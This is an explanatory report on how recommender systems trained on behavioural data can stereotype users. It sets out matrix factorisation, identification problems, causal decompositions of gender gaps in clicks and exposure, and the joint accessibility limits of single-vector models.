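# How Recommender Systems Amplify Social Stereotypes, and Why User Choice Is Hard to Separate from Platform Influence

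## What recommender systems learn from behaviour

A recommender system is software that picks or ranks items, such as films, songs, posts, products or job advertisements, by predicting how each user will respond to them. Netflix uses one to arrange its home page, and the social network X uses one to fill its main feed. These systems rely mostly on behavioural traces, which are records of what people click, watch, skip, rate, buy or apply for.

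Tastes differ on average between men and women and between age groups, and records of what people click and watch reflect those differences. Software fitted to these records can therefore treat someone as a typical member of a group, even though no engineer wrote a rule about groups. It is also hard to tell from the records whether people want what a platform shows them, because earlier recommendations influenced what they clicked and watched. A long history of make-up videos may come from a liking for make-up, a feed that offered little else, or some of each.

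### One recommendation, step by step

Recommender systems predict a user's response to an item in two broad ways. The first relies on descriptions of the items. For example, trained analysts score each song on hundreds of musical characteristics for the Music Genome Project, which the internet radio service Pandora uses. The second, collaborative filtering, predicts a user's responses from those of users with similar records and needs no descriptions of the items. Koren, Bell and Volinsky published an influential account of this method, *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (2009), while their team was leading the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings.

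The platform gathers its traces into a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Nearly every cell is empty, because nobody has rated more than a sliver of the catalogue. A fitting procedure then assigns every user and every item a vector, meaning a short list of numbers, usually 20 to 100 of them. To predict how user $u$ will rate item $i$, the software multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Mathematicians call this the inner product:

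$$\hat r_{ui} = q_i^{\top} p_u$$

Here $p_u$ is the user's vector and $q_i$ the item's. Fitting means searching for the vectors whose predictions miss the known ratings $r_{ui}$ by as little as possible:

$$\min_{q,p} \sum_{(u,i)\ \text{known}} (r_{ui} - q_i^{\top} p_u)^2 + \lambda\,(\lVert q_i\rVert^2 + \lVert p_u\rVert^2)$$

The term with $\lambda$ penalises large numbers to keep the model from fitting noise in the data. The platform then uses the vectors to score items for a user, shows the few that score highest, records what the user does, and adjusts the vectors.

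An invented site has four videos and a viewer, Nadia, whose history so far is mostly sport. Her vector is (1, 0.5), and scores are measured in stars above or below a video's average rating. Her score for the match highlights is 1 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.4.

| Video | Vector | Nadia's score | Her score after one low rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match highlights | (1.2, 0.4) | 1.4 | 1.08 |
| Street-food tour | (0.4, 1.2) | 1.0 | 0.81 |
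| Tactics lecture | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Make-up tutorial | (−1.0, 0.8) | −0.6 | −0.42 |

If the site shows two videos, Nadia gets the highlights and the food tour. Suppose she dislikes these highlights and rates them 0.6 stars below average. The prediction was two stars too high, so the software moves her vector a small step to shrink the error. If we leave out the penalty and use a step size of 0.1, each number in her vector changes by 0.1 × (−2) × the matching number for the highlights. Her vector becomes (0.76, 0.42), which changes all four scores.

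Nadia did nothing related to make-up, but the make-up tutorial goes up because its first number has the opposite sign to that of the highlights. Nobody decided what that number stands for. The signs come from other people's ratings, in which viewers on this site who liked either the tutorial or the highlights tended not to like the other.

Large platforms now add a good deal to this scheme, though their data is still mostly behaviour. X's feed uses inner products only to narrow the pool of posts from accounts the user does not follow, according to the description published with its code (X, 2026). A transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, then uses the user's history of likes, replies and shares to estimate the probability of 15 actions for each post, from liking it to reporting its author. The final score is a weighted sum of those probabilities, with negative weights for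 actions such as blocking and muting.

### Group membership without a field for it

The ratings that Netflix released for its contest came from about 500,000 anonymous customers. When Koren and colleagues fitted vectors to them and plotted the films, the most important dimension ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films for "a male or adolescent audience" to serious dramas and comedies with strong female leads. These labels are the researchers' interpretation, and someone else might have described the dimension as "silly versus serious". A gendered dimension would be unsurprising, though, because each dimension is fitted to reduce prediction error. If a difference between men's and women's tastes is among the largest regularities in the ratings, a dimension that tracks it reduces the error a lot. That dimension then works as a proxy for gender, which the data don't include.

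Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, looked for such stand-ins more directly. They fitted 20-number vectors to purchases and ratings from Amazon's fashion section, with no product categories in the training data, and used a second network to re-express each item's vector as a combination of 50 features. Six of the 50 responded mainly to women's clothing, lingerie and shoes. For 50 sampled users, they turned those six features up or down by half and recomputed the recommendations. The share of women's products rose from 53% to 54% with the features turned up and fell to 52% with them turned down. Behaviour alone therefore produced gendered features, but changing these six had little effect on the recommendations. Fashion data is also about the easiest place to find such features, because clothes are already divided by gender.

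The inference can also run the other way, from a record to the person. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems*, cite an earlier experiment by Weinsberg and colleagues that recovered users' gender from film ratings with 80% accuracy. That figure needs some care, because always guessing "man" will also do well where most users are men. Still, engineers are working to prevent such inferences. *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* (2024) describes a way to train a model so that gender and age can no longer be inferred from its user vectors, which deleting the gender column alone would not achieve.

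The best-known case involving race is a 2018 complaint by Netflix users, who posted screenshots of promotional images that seemed to follow the viewer's race. One image for *Like Father* showed two Black supporting actors, although the film's stars, Kristen Bell and Kelsey Grammer, are white. Netflix replied that it does not ask members for their race and personalises only on viewing history, as Axios reported in *The pitfalls of online personalization* (2018). Both the users and Netflix could be right. If someone has watched many films with Black leads, software that picks the image most likely to win a click may well pick the Black actors, and that kind of viewing correlates with race. The screenshots are not enough to establish whether the images varied with race, because nobody knew how often other viewers saw the same ones.

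Class could influence recommendations in the same way, though this is an inference, not a measured result. Netflix lists time of day, preferred language and device among the signals it uses. Using an old phone is plausibly related to income, and regularly watching at four in the morning is plausibly related to shift work.

### Grundy, which used stereotypes on purpose

Stereotypes entered recommendation much earlier, as a design method. *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) describes Grundy, a program that acted as a librarian and suggested novels. Grundy had no record of a new visitor. Rich argued that people with so little information about someone rely on clusters of traits, assuming, for example, that a judge is probably over forty, well educated and fairly affluent. Grundy stored such clusters explicitly, as lists of traits, each with a value (for many traits, from −5 to 5) and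 a confidence rating from 0 to 1,000. Certain events, which Rich called triggers, activated a stereotype.

In the sample session, a user types the name John Greene. "John" triggers the MAN stereotype, which adds a tolerance for violence, a taste for suspense and fast plots, and a dislike of romance to his profile. He describes himself in several words, including "Jewish", and Grundy infers that he is politically liberal. On that basis, it offers him a novel about a Catholic schoolgirl who almost becomes a nun. When he turns it down, Grundy goes through its reasons one at a time until he confirms that the relationship of man to God does not interest him, then corrects that entry in his profile.

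Twenty-three people tried Grundy. They judged 102 of its suggestions good and 39 bad, a success rate of 72%. When it picked books at random, they judged 54 good and 60 bad, or 47%. The user models as a whole helped, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the gender stereotype, because the models also drew on the words people chose to describe themselves. In the random condition, Grundy also picked at random which features of a book to mention, so some of the gain may have come from more persuasive descriptions.

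Rich did not want a program to be stuck with "the prejudices of its designer", so Grundy revised its stereotypes as people used it. The MAN stereotype began with strong values for speed and suspense, but both fell considerably because the men who used Grundy were intellectuals who also liked philosophical novels. Anyone could open the file and see these changes. Each entry in a user's profile also named the stereotype it came from. A vector such as (0.76, 0.42) doesn't record where its values came from, and Nadia has no way to tell the site why its guess about her was wrong.

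### Four things that "stereotyping" can mean

Suppose Nadia likes football and make-up videos equally and watches about the same amount of each. Four different claims about her are easy to confuse.

On average, women on the site may watch more make-up videos and less football than men do, and that difference can be real whatever Nadia herself watches.

A stereotype is a generalisation about a social group that someone applies to its individual members, as when a colleague assumes that Nadia has no interest in the match because she is a woman. Stereotypes can be right about which group likes something more but exaggerate the difference. Wühr, Lange and Schwarz (2017), in *Tears or Fears?*, asked 150 people, most of them students in Germany, whether men or women prefer each of 17 film genres, and asked a separate sample about their own preferences. The first group held gender stereotypes about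 15 genres, while the second group's preferences differed by gender for 11. Most of the stereotypes were right about which gender liked a genre more, but they overstated the difference for 10 of the 17 genres.

Stereotyping by a recommender means treating a user as more typical of a group than the user's own record supports. If Nadia's record is half football and half make-up, and the site offers her three make-up videos for every football video because that is closer to what women there usually watch, it is stereotyping her. If it offers her equal amounts it is not, however lopsided other women's feeds may be. Ahn and Lin (2023), in *Break Out of a Pigeonhole*, turn this idea into a measurement:

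$$ST_u = D(p, \bar P) - D(q, \bar Q)$$

In this formula, $p$ is the mix of genres in the user's record, $q$ is the mix in the recommendations, $\bar P$ and $\bar Q$ are the averages of each over a set of users, and $D$ is a distance between two mixes. A positive value means that the recommendations are closer to the average than the record is. This relates to gender only if the averages are taken over women specifically. If the site pushed every woman towards make-up by a similar amount, the average would shift too, and the measure could stay near zero. Ahn and Lin count that kind of shift separately, as bias.

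The site might also make the opposite mistake and stop showing Nadia make-up because it has grouped her with football fans, who are mostly male. Guo, Krauth and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems* that when a system represents each user with a single vector, some pairs of items may never appear together in anyone's short list of recommendations.

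Unequal treatment on a stated attribute differs from stereotyping. It occurs when the software or an advertiser reads a field marked "female" and acts on it, for example by withholding a job advertisement. Axios noted in 2018 that Facebook had stopped letting advertisers exclude people by demographics, partly to prevent discrimination in hiring. Netflix says it does not use age or gender in its recommendations, but those recommendations could still reflect stereotypes. Conversely, a site could use Nadia's gender as a weak first guess and let her own record outweigh it within a week.

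### Amplification compared with what

People often complain that recommenders amplify stereotyped content. Amplification is an increase over a baseline, and researchers use at least three baselines. If a user named Nadia had a feed that copied her record exactly, it would be 40% make-up, 40% football and 20% other things.

| Baseline | Make-up under the baseline | Nadia's feed, at 40% |
|---|---|---|
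| Her own past record | 40% | no amplification |
| The site's front page without personalisation | 10% | four times as much |
| What she would endorse on reflection | 50% | a reduction |

She chose 50% because she hopes to train as a make-up artist. If she had decided that the videos took up too much of her evenings and that 20% was enough, the same feed would count as doubling them. Two researchers could both calculate correctly from this feed and still disagree about whether it amplifies anything.

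None of the baselines is neutral. The past record already contains the effects of earlier recommendations, which can start a feedback loop. Without personalisation, a platform still has to choose what to put on the front page. New Netflix members who skip choosing a few favourites get "a diverse and popular set of titles", and what is popular depends on who the other members are. Reflection is arguably closest to what people mean by choice, but the only way to learn about it is to ask people, and their answers are unreliable. In 1979, Rich cited psychologists who said that people are poor at reporting their own mental processes and, when describing themselves, tend to mention whatever sets them apart from the people around them.

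Amplification concerns exposure, meaning what the site shows Nadia. What she then watches is partly selection, which is what she would have chosen anyway, and partly influence, which is the difference the recommendations make. Separating the two requires a counterfactual, meaning what the same user would have watched under a different recommendation rule. Suppose Nadia watches five hours of make-up videos a week with her personal feed and would have watched three with the common front page. Relative to that front page, three hours are selection and two are influence. The split might be different relative to another alternative, such as a bare search box.

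A feed can influence people by steering what they watch or by changing what they want. If Nadia went back to the front page after six months and her viewing fell to three hours, the feed had been steering her without changing her preferences. If she kept watching five hours, her preferences may have changed, but many things other than the feed could have changed them in six months. The site's records include the five hours she watched with the feed, but not how much she would watch without it.

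## Why records of behaviour cannot separate choice from influence

In October 2026 Lean In, a nonprofit founded to help women advance at work, published a survey of 2,984 American adults about two kinds of online content. "Manosphere" channels promote a narrow, aggressive idea of manhood and often blame feminism for men's troubles. "Tradwife" channels glamorise the life of a homemaker whose husband makes the decisions. *Manosphere & Tradwife Content at Work* (2026) reports that 58% of men who often view such content agree that men are naturally better suited to lead, compared with 19% of men who seldom view it. The figures for agreeing that women are too emotional for high-pressure roles are 50% and 14%. The survey did not measure what any recommender showed respondents.

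Several explanations, alone or in combination, could fit these numbers. The videos may have changed the men's minds. Men who already held these views may have looked for the videos. Or a recommender may have sent the videos to men whose records resembled those of earlier fans. A man who watches weightlifting clips could get manosphere videos without searching for them, because other weightlifting fans liked them. If men with that kind of record also tend to hold traditional views, frequent viewing would go with agreement even if no video had persuaded anyone. Lean In wrote only that the content "may be shifting" men's views, but HR Brew dropped that caution in its headline, *‘Manosphere’ content deepens gender bias against women in the workplace, research finds* (2026).

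Among men who do not find tradwife content appealing, 38% of frequent viewers and 17% of infrequent viewers think men are better suited to lead. Hinchliffe (2026), in *Sheryl Sandberg's Lean In says tradwife content is hurting women at work*, asks why such men would watch it, and points to feeds that choose posts by predicted interest. That is plausible, and it makes deliberate searching a weaker explanation for these men. But a man may dislike tradwife videos and enjoy manosphere ones, or be shown both because of other habits that go with his views.

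The gap is also smaller among these men, at 21 percentage points against 39 for men overall. This could be because part of the larger gap came from men watching what they already agreed with. It could also be because the videos persuaded some men to like the genre, since those men would no longer count among the people who dislike it.

### Three worlds with the same clicks

Clicks are ambiguous in the same way. In an invented example, a site shows each woman 100 items, some of type A (such as make-up videos) and some of type B (such as football). On average, she clicks 8 A items and 2 B items. At least three different situations would produce those clicks.

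| | Items shown (A / B) | Click rate (A / B) | Clicks (A / B) | Source of the imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 50 / 50 | 16% / 4% | 8 / 2 | Women prefer A |
| World 2 | 80 / 20 | 10% / 10% | 8 / 2 | The site shows more A |
| World 3 | 50 / 50 today, 80 / 20 last year | 16% / 4% today, 10% / 10% a year ago | 8 / 2 | Last year's feed created a preference for A |

The number of clicks is the number of items shown multiplied by the click rate. Someone who knows only that there were 8 clicks cannot work out the other two numbers, and data on a million more women with the same averages would not help. Economists call this an identification problem. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski, 2006) distinguishes such problems from the uncertainty caused by small samples. Recommender systems are limited in the same way. *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment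 Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (2026) notes that if two models imply the same pattern of interactions, a system fitted only to interactions cannot distinguish them, even with unlimited data.

The difference matters when someone wants to change the site. If the site switched to showing 50 items of each type, nothing would change in World 1, where the feed is already even. In World 2, women would click 5 A items and 5 B items, and the apparent preference for make-up would disappear.

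With exposure records, a researcher can tell World 1 from World 2 by dividing clicks by items shown. Many datasets lack them. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *CSRec*, point out that the usual purchase histories contain only the items people accepted, so a recommendation that someone turned down leaves no trace. Methods that have to work without exposure records often assume the following:

$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{shown}) \times P(\text{relevant})$$

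*Adversarial Counterfactual Learning and Evaluation for Recommender System* (2020) points out that this assumes the items on display are no more relevant than the rest, among items and users with the same recorded features. But recommenders are designed to display the more relevant items. This is a problem in World 2 even when the exposure records are complete. The site probably showed its 20 most promising football videos but had to go much further down its list to find 80 make-up videos. If so, equal click rates would hide a stronger liking for make-up.

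Today's exposure records cannot reveal the site's influence in World 3. A year ago, women there clicked A and B equally often. The site then showed them mostly A for a year, they acquired a taste for it, and a redesign evened out the feed. Anyone who looks only at current records will conclude that these women simply prefer make-up. In the terms of the previous section, World 2 is steering and World 3 is preference change. Old logs would help by showing the click rates drifting apart, but a new fashion or a new group of friends could also have caused the drift. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, traces this difficulty to the economist James Heckman's work from 1981 onwards. When people keep choosing the same thing, their earlier choices may have caused the later ones, or a lasting taste may have caused them all.

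### Why "what share is influence?" may have no single answer

Suppose the exposure records exist and everyone accepts the click rates. The site shows each man 50 A items, and he clicks 4% of them, or 2 on average. It shows each woman 80, and she clicks 16%, or 12.8 on average. We then want to know how much of the 10.8-click gap comes from exposure.

One way to answer is to start with the men's figures and replace them one at a time with the women's. The result depends on which figure changes first.

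| Order | After the first change | After the second | Exposure's part | Click rate's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure first | 80 × 4% = 3.2 | 12.8 | 1.2 (11%) | 9.6 (89%) |
| Exposure last | 50 × 16% = 8.0 | 12.8 | 4.8 (44%) | 6.0 (56%) |

The 30 extra items bring 1.2 clicks from people who click 4% of the time and 4.8 from people who click 16% of the time. The 3.6-click difference exists only because women both get more A items and click them more often. Asking how much of it comes from exposure is like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. Averaging 1.2 and 4.8 attributes 3.0 clicks to exposure, or 28% of the total gap in clicks, but that is just a convention for splitting the 3.6.

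Both answers in the table are correct, but they answer different questions. If each group's click rate stayed the same, men would click 1.2 more A items if the site gave them the women's feed, and women would click 4.8 fewer if it gave them the men's feed. Someone who reports that "exposure explains 11% of the gap" has chosen between those two changes, perhaps without noticing.

Yu and Elwert (2023), in *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*, give a general formula for splitting such gaps, which they apply to college education and income. Suppose there are 100 A items available. For each person and item, let $D$ be 1 if the site shows the item and 0 if not. Let $Y$ be 1 if the person clicks it, $Y^0$ what the person would do if the site did not show it, and $\tau$ the difference that showing it makes. With $w$ for women and $m$ for men, the gap per item is:

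$$\begin{aligned} E_w(Y)-E_m(Y) = {}& \underbrace{E_w(Y^0)-E_m(Y^0)}_{\text{baseline}} + \underbrace{E_m(\tau)\,[E_w(D)-E_m(D)]}_{\text{prevalence}} \\ &+ \underbrace{E_w(D)\,[E_w(\tau)-E_m(\tau)]}_{\text{effect}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_w(D,\tau)-\mathrm{Cov}_m(D,\tau)}_{\text{selection}} \end{aligned}$$

If nobody can click an item the site does not show, the baseline is zero. The prevalence term is 0.04 × (0.8 − 0.5), or 1.2 clicks per 100 items, and the effect term is 0.8 × (0.16 − 0.04), or 9.6. Yu and Elwert note that the scaling depends on whose treatment, here exposure, changes. If the women's exposure changed instead, the prevalence term would be 0.16 × (0.8 − 0.5), or 4.8.

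The last term compares how well the site matches items to women with how well it matches them to men, and it is zero if the site does both equally well. "Selection" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in this report. In the sums above, both covariances are zero because we assumed that the site picks items without regard to who would click them. Real recommenders are designed to pick the items with the highest $\tau$. If a site had more data on women and matched items to them better, part of the gap would come from that better matching, and the click rates on displayed items would overstate how much women like A items in general.

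### The outcome nobody observes

The symbols $Y^0$ and $\tau$ come from the potential outcomes framework, which also helps state the problem with the Lean In figures clearly. For each man, let $Y(1)$ be 1 if he would agree that men are better suited to lead after watching a lot of this content, and 0 if he would not. Let $Y(0)$ be his answer, coded the same way, if he had watched little of it. The content's influence on him is $Y(1) - Y(0)$. Each man has watched either a lot or a little, so nobody can observe both answers. *A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

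Comparing groups does not get around it. With $D = 1$ for frequent viewers and $D = 0$ for infrequent ones, the gap in the survey is a sum:

$$E[Y \mid D{=}1] - E[Y \mid D{=}0] = \underbrace{E[Y(1)-Y(0) \mid D{=}1]}_{\text{influence}} + \underbrace{E[Y(0) \mid D{=}1] - E[Y(0) \mid D{=}0]}_{\text{selection}}$$

The left side is 58% minus 19%, or 39 points. If 19% of the frequent viewers would have agreed without the videos, influence accounts for all 39 points. If 40% would have, influence accounts for 18 points and selection for the other 21. If 58% would have, the videos made no difference on average.

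Manski recommends starting with what follows from the data alone, then adding assumptions one by one. The missing percentage must lie between 0 and 100, so, leaving aside sampling error, frequent viewing raised agreement among these men by at most 58 points or lowered it by at most 42. If we assume that the content never turned a man against the statement, the effect lies between 0 and 58 points. If we also assume that the frequent viewers, had they watched little, would have agreed at least as often as the infrequent viewers do, the range narrows to between 0 and 39. Both assumptions seem reasonable, though a crude video could turn someone against the statement, and the range still includes zero. Getting to a single number takes stronger assumptions, which are easier to doubt. Manski calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility.

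The usual strong assumption is ignorability, which means that among people with the same recorded characteristics, who gets a treatment is unrelated to how they would respond to it. Assigning the treatment by coin toss makes this true, but a recommender tends to make it false, because people's preferences affect both what they click now and what they clicked before, and those earlier clicks affect what the site recommends. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, call this algorithmic confounding.

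For a single recommendation, the treatment is showing an item and the outcome is whether the user consumes it. *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation* (2015) uses this setup and assumes that no one consumes an item without exposure to it. The assumption is safe if exposure includes every way of coming across the item, but a platform's log of recommendations leaves some out. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, audited six months of logs from a mobile news app where readers could also reach articles through search, notifications, headline sections and category tabs. The day's logged recommendation list contained the clicked article only 11.3% of the time, compared with 9.1% expected from the pool of candidate articles on the same dates. Even those matches may not be clicks on recommendations, because the logs do not record whether an article reached the screen, or whether the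 app made the list before or after the click that day.

### Friends who resemble each other

Social scientists studied this problem long before personalised feeds were common. Manski (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, uses pupils at one school to distinguish three possible reasons why members of a group often behave alike. A pupil's marks may rise because classmates' marks rise, or because classmates come from richer families. The pupils may also all do well because they share good teachers, without influencing one another.

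Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, named the difficulty of separating such explanations the reflection problem. Someone who watched a person and a mirror image move together, and knew nothing about optics, could not work out from the movements alone which caused which. His basic model, with one direct cause, is:

$$y = \beta\,E(y \mid x) + \gamma z + u$$

Here $y$ is a pupil's score, $E(y \mid x)$ is the average score at school $x$, $z$ is weekly hours of maths, which affect scores directly and are the same for every pupil in a school, and $u$ is everything else. If we average both sides over the school and solve for the average score, we get $\gamma z/(1-\beta)$. We can therefore estimate the ratio $\gamma/(1-\beta)$ from the data, but not $\beta$ or $\gamma$ separately.

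Suppose scores are 2 points higher for each extra hour of maths. Each hour may add 2 points, with no influence between pupils. Or it may add 1 point, with each pupil also gaining half a point for every point on the school average, which gives the same result because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Tutoring half the class would help the other half only in the second case. Manski found that the prospects of telling such cases apart improve when $z$ varies within groups and is moderately related to group membership. He also found that researchers who don't already know which group people respond to cannot find out from their behaviour.

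Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, moved from groups to individual friendships. Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties. They ask why Ian might jump off a bridge if his friend Joey did. Joey may have inspired him. The two may have become friends because they both like jumping off bridges, or because they both like roller coasters, and the same unrecorded taste for thrills leads them both to jump. They may also both be jumping because the bridge is collapsing.

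An unrecorded taste for thrills is enough to confound the analysis. Joey's jump is evidence that he seeks thrills and, because he and Ian are friends, that Ian does too. Thrill-seekers are more likely to jump, so Joey's behaviour predicts Ian's later behaviour whether or not Joey influences him. Adjusting for Ian's past jumps or recorded traits does not remove this link. Shalizi and Thomas proved that observational data cannot separate influence from the effect of a hidden shared trait without strong assumptions or better measurement of that trait.

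Other researchers had hoped that one-sided friendships would help separate influence from similarity. If Ian names Joey as a friend and Joey does not name Ian, influence should run mostly from Joey to Ian, while similarity is the same in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas ran 5,000 simulations of 400 people with a hidden trait and no influence. In about 77% of the runs, the apparent effect was still larger from the named friend to the person who named them.

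Another of their simulations bears more directly on stereotypes. They gave each person one of two permanent traits, made people with the same trait more likely to be connected, and assigned everyone a first choice, red or black, by coin toss. At each step, a random person nearly always copied the choice of a random neighbour. After 3,000 steps, one colour was clearly associated with one trait, although the trait had no effect on anyone's choice. Within a single run, the association became significant in one direction and later in the other. In a comparison network where connections did not depend on the trait, the associations were much weaker. The model is simple, but it shows that copying among similar people can produce what looks like a group taste.

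### What carries over to recommenders

Collaborative filtering also links people who already resemble each other and shows each of them what the others clicked. If two linked women click the same make-up video, they may have done so because of the recommendation, or because they share the taste that led the software to link them. The copying result suggests that chance early clicks by some women could spread to women with similar records and end up looking like a female preference. A gap between men's and women's clicks is therefore weak evidence that their tastes differ.

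Recommenders are easier to study than friendships in one important way, because a platform holds the data it uses to compute recommendations, while nobody has a full record of why Ian and Joey became friends. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) shows how ordinary engineering can still introduce hidden confounders, even though such systems seem immune to them. Teams simplify their data, run tests and split systems into modules, and end up ignoring information that the platform recorded. For instance, one team's software might choose videos partly from a user's recent searches, while another team analyses the clicks without the searches. The second team will credit the recommendations with clicks that came from an interest the user had already typed into the search box.

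Knowing all the software's inputs is not enough to separate choice from influence either. If the software always shows the same items to users with the same inputs, a researcher cannot compare them with users who had those inputs but saw something else. A platform can fix this by partly randomizing the ranking, which is much harder to do with friendships. Outside researchers usually have neither the inputs nor the power to change the ranking.

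For social networks, there is also a partial solution. *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations* (Shalizi and McFowland, 2016) proves that if ties form according to certain models, the overall pattern of ties reveals enough about the hidden traits to estimate influence. *A Bayesian Approach to Estimate Causal Peer Influence* (Um, 2024) extends the idea to several networks at once and applies it to teachers who ask each other for advice. The user vectors inside a recommender also summarise hidden tastes, but the platform fits them to clicks that its own earlier recommendations affected. In World 3, a researcher who compared women with the same vectors would therefore be holding fixed the taste that last year's feed created.

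### What each question would need

Some of these questions need only better records. Others need an experiment, or a decision about what to compare.

| Question | Evidence needed | What a researcher must still assume or decide |
|---|---|---|
| Did the site show women more A items? | Exposure logs for women and men | That logged items reached the screen |
| Would women click fewer A items now with a different feed? | Clicks from comparable women with each feed, ideally assigned at random | Without random assignment, that nothing unrecorded affects both feed and clicks |
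| Did the feed create their taste for A? | Random assignment to different feeds for months, then the same feed for everyone | That women who left the site in the meantime do not distort the comparison |
| How much of the gap between women and men comes from exposure? | Each group's click rate at both levels of exposure | Whose exposure to change |

When random assignment is impossible, researchers can look for instrumental variables, which are outside events that change what people see without otherwise affecting what they do. They can also reweight existing logs to correct for uneven exposure. With bots that copy real users, they can find out what a different recommendation rule would have shown a person, but not what that person would have clicked.

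Interviewing the men in Lean In's survey a second time would help establish whether the viewing or the beliefs came first, but it would not settle the question. A man whose views are already shifting may start watching such videos before he would agree with a blunt statement about women. A stronger study would ask men about women and leadership, randomly reduce this content in some of their feeds, and ask again months later. It would estimate how this content in the feed affects men's beliefs, but not the effect of videos they look up themselves.

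## How models trained on recorded tastes stereotype users

A researcher can compare a person's viewing record with the recommendations a model makes from it without knowing what produced the record. If football makes up half the record but only a quarter of the recommendations, the model has reduced its share. Much of the research on stereotyping by recommenders works this way. Researchers train standard algorithms on a public dataset and examine the resulting recommendations, which no user ever sees.

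### Two videos that no viewer can get together

Guo and colleagues point out that collaborative filtering carries over dislikes as well as likes. If Alice and Bob both like one item and Alice dislikes a second, the software lowers its estimate of how much Bob will like the second. When someone has two interests that rarely go together in the population, this can keep the software from recommending items for both.

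Suppose a site shows each user the $K$ items with the highest scores, where a score is the inner product of the user's vector $u$ and the item's vector $v_j$. A set $S$ of $K$ items is jointly accessible if at least one user vector would make the site show exactly that set. The system as a whole satisfies joint accessibility if this holds for every set of $K$ items:

$$\text{for every } S \text{ with } |S| = K \text{ there is a } u \in \mathbb{R}^d \text{ such that } u^{\top} v_i > u^{\top} v_j \text{ for all } i \in S,\ j \notin S$$

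The definition allows any vector, including ones that no real user has. If a set fails the test, no click history could produce it, because a user's history affects the scores only through $u$.

The invented site from the first section can rank any of its four videos first for some viewer, but it can't show every pair together. The match highlights, with the vector (1.2, 0.4), come first for a viewer with the vector (1, 0). The street-food tour (0.4, 1.2) comes first for (0, 1), the tactics lecture (0.8, −0.6) for (1, −1), and the make-up tutorial (−1.0, 0.8) for (−1, 0). But if the site shows each viewer two videos, no viewer vector will make it show the highlights and the make-up tutorial together.

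On a graph, the four videos form a four-sided figure with the highlights and the make-up tutorial at opposite corners. Scores rise steadily in one direction across the graph, so a straight line must separate the top two videos from the others. No straight line can do that here, because the diagonal from the highlights to the make-up tutorial crosses the diagonal from the food tour to the lecture. The crossing point also gives an equation that holds for every viewer, where each name stands for that video's score:

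$$0.71 \times \text{highlights} + 0.29 \times \text{make-up} \approx 0.38 \times \text{lecture} + 0.62 \times \text{food tour}$$

If both videos on the left outscored both on the right, the two sides could not be equal.

For larger catalogues, Guo and colleagues proved a general condition. Add up the vectors in every possible set of $K$ items and plot the sums. The convex hull of those points is the shape that a rubber band would make if stretched around them, and a set is accessible if and only if its sum is one of the corners:

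$$\sum_{i \in S} v_i \ \text{ is a vertex of } \ \mathrm{conv}\Big\{ \sum_{i \in S'} v_i \,:\, |S'| = K \Big\}$$

This works because a set's total score is the inner product of $u$ with the sum of the set's vectors, and only a corner can be the single furthest point in some direction.

| Pair of videos | Sum of vectors | Corner of the hull? |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights and food tour | (1.6, 1.6) | Yes |
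| Highlights and lecture | (2.0, −0.2) | Yes |
| Food tour and make-up | (−0.6, 2.0) | Yes |
| Lecture and make-up | (−0.2, 0.2) | Yes |
| Highlights and make-up | (0.2, 1.2) | No |
| Food tour and lecture | (1.2, 0.6) | No |

There is an easier test for pairs when all the item vectors have the same length. Each item is then a point on a sphere, and it has a cell (a Voronoi cell) containing all the points at least as close to it as to any other item:

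$$C_i = \{x : d(x, v_i) \le d(x, v_j) \text{ for all } j\}$$

A site that shows two items at a time can show a given pair if and only if their cells share a border. When the four videos' vectors are rescaled to equal length, they lie on a circle, with the highlights between the lecture and the food tour and the make-up tutorial on the far side. The site therefore cannot show the highlights and the make-up tutorial together. Adding videos does not change this, because a new video can separate neighbours but cannot make a separated pair adjacent.

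Guo and colleagues test what a real system would do with someone who has an impossible combination of tastes by constructing a user who likes only two items. They look for the vector whose scores come closest to 1 for those two items and 0 for the rest. For a viewer who likes only the highlights and the make-up tutorial, that vector is about (0.11, 0.47). It gives the food tour 0.61, the highlights 0.32 and the make-up tutorial 0.27. The site would therefore show her the food tour and the highlights, although she has no interest in food.

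Guo and colleagues call this stereotyping because the system treats everyone who likes one item as not liking the other, regardless of their own ratings. The system needs no demographic labels to do this, but if the taste is more common among men, the result will look like a gender stereotype.

### Minority tastes, simulated and real

A simulation in the same paper examined which users lose most. It used 20,000 users and 500 items in five topics, one of which the researchers made unlike the others. The minority, a fifth of the users, liked that topic and one of the majority topics equally, while everyone else liked only majority topics. The researchers trained a standard single-vector model on a sample of ratings, with no data on who belonged to the minority.

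More than 99% of the items in minority users' two-item lists came from the minority topic, compared with about 45% if the recommendations had been based on their true tastes. None of these users got a list that mixed topics, although 30% of the lists should have. Similarly, a real person who enjoys both Bollywood musicals and Hollywood thrillers might be recommended only musicals on a site where most thriller fans dislike them.

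These percentages are weak evidence about real platforms, because the researchers gave the simulated users two separate interests, which a single vector represents badly, and made the minority topic opposed to the rest. But the simulation shows that ratings alone can produce an extreme result, even when nobody intends it and the minority's own ratings contradict it.

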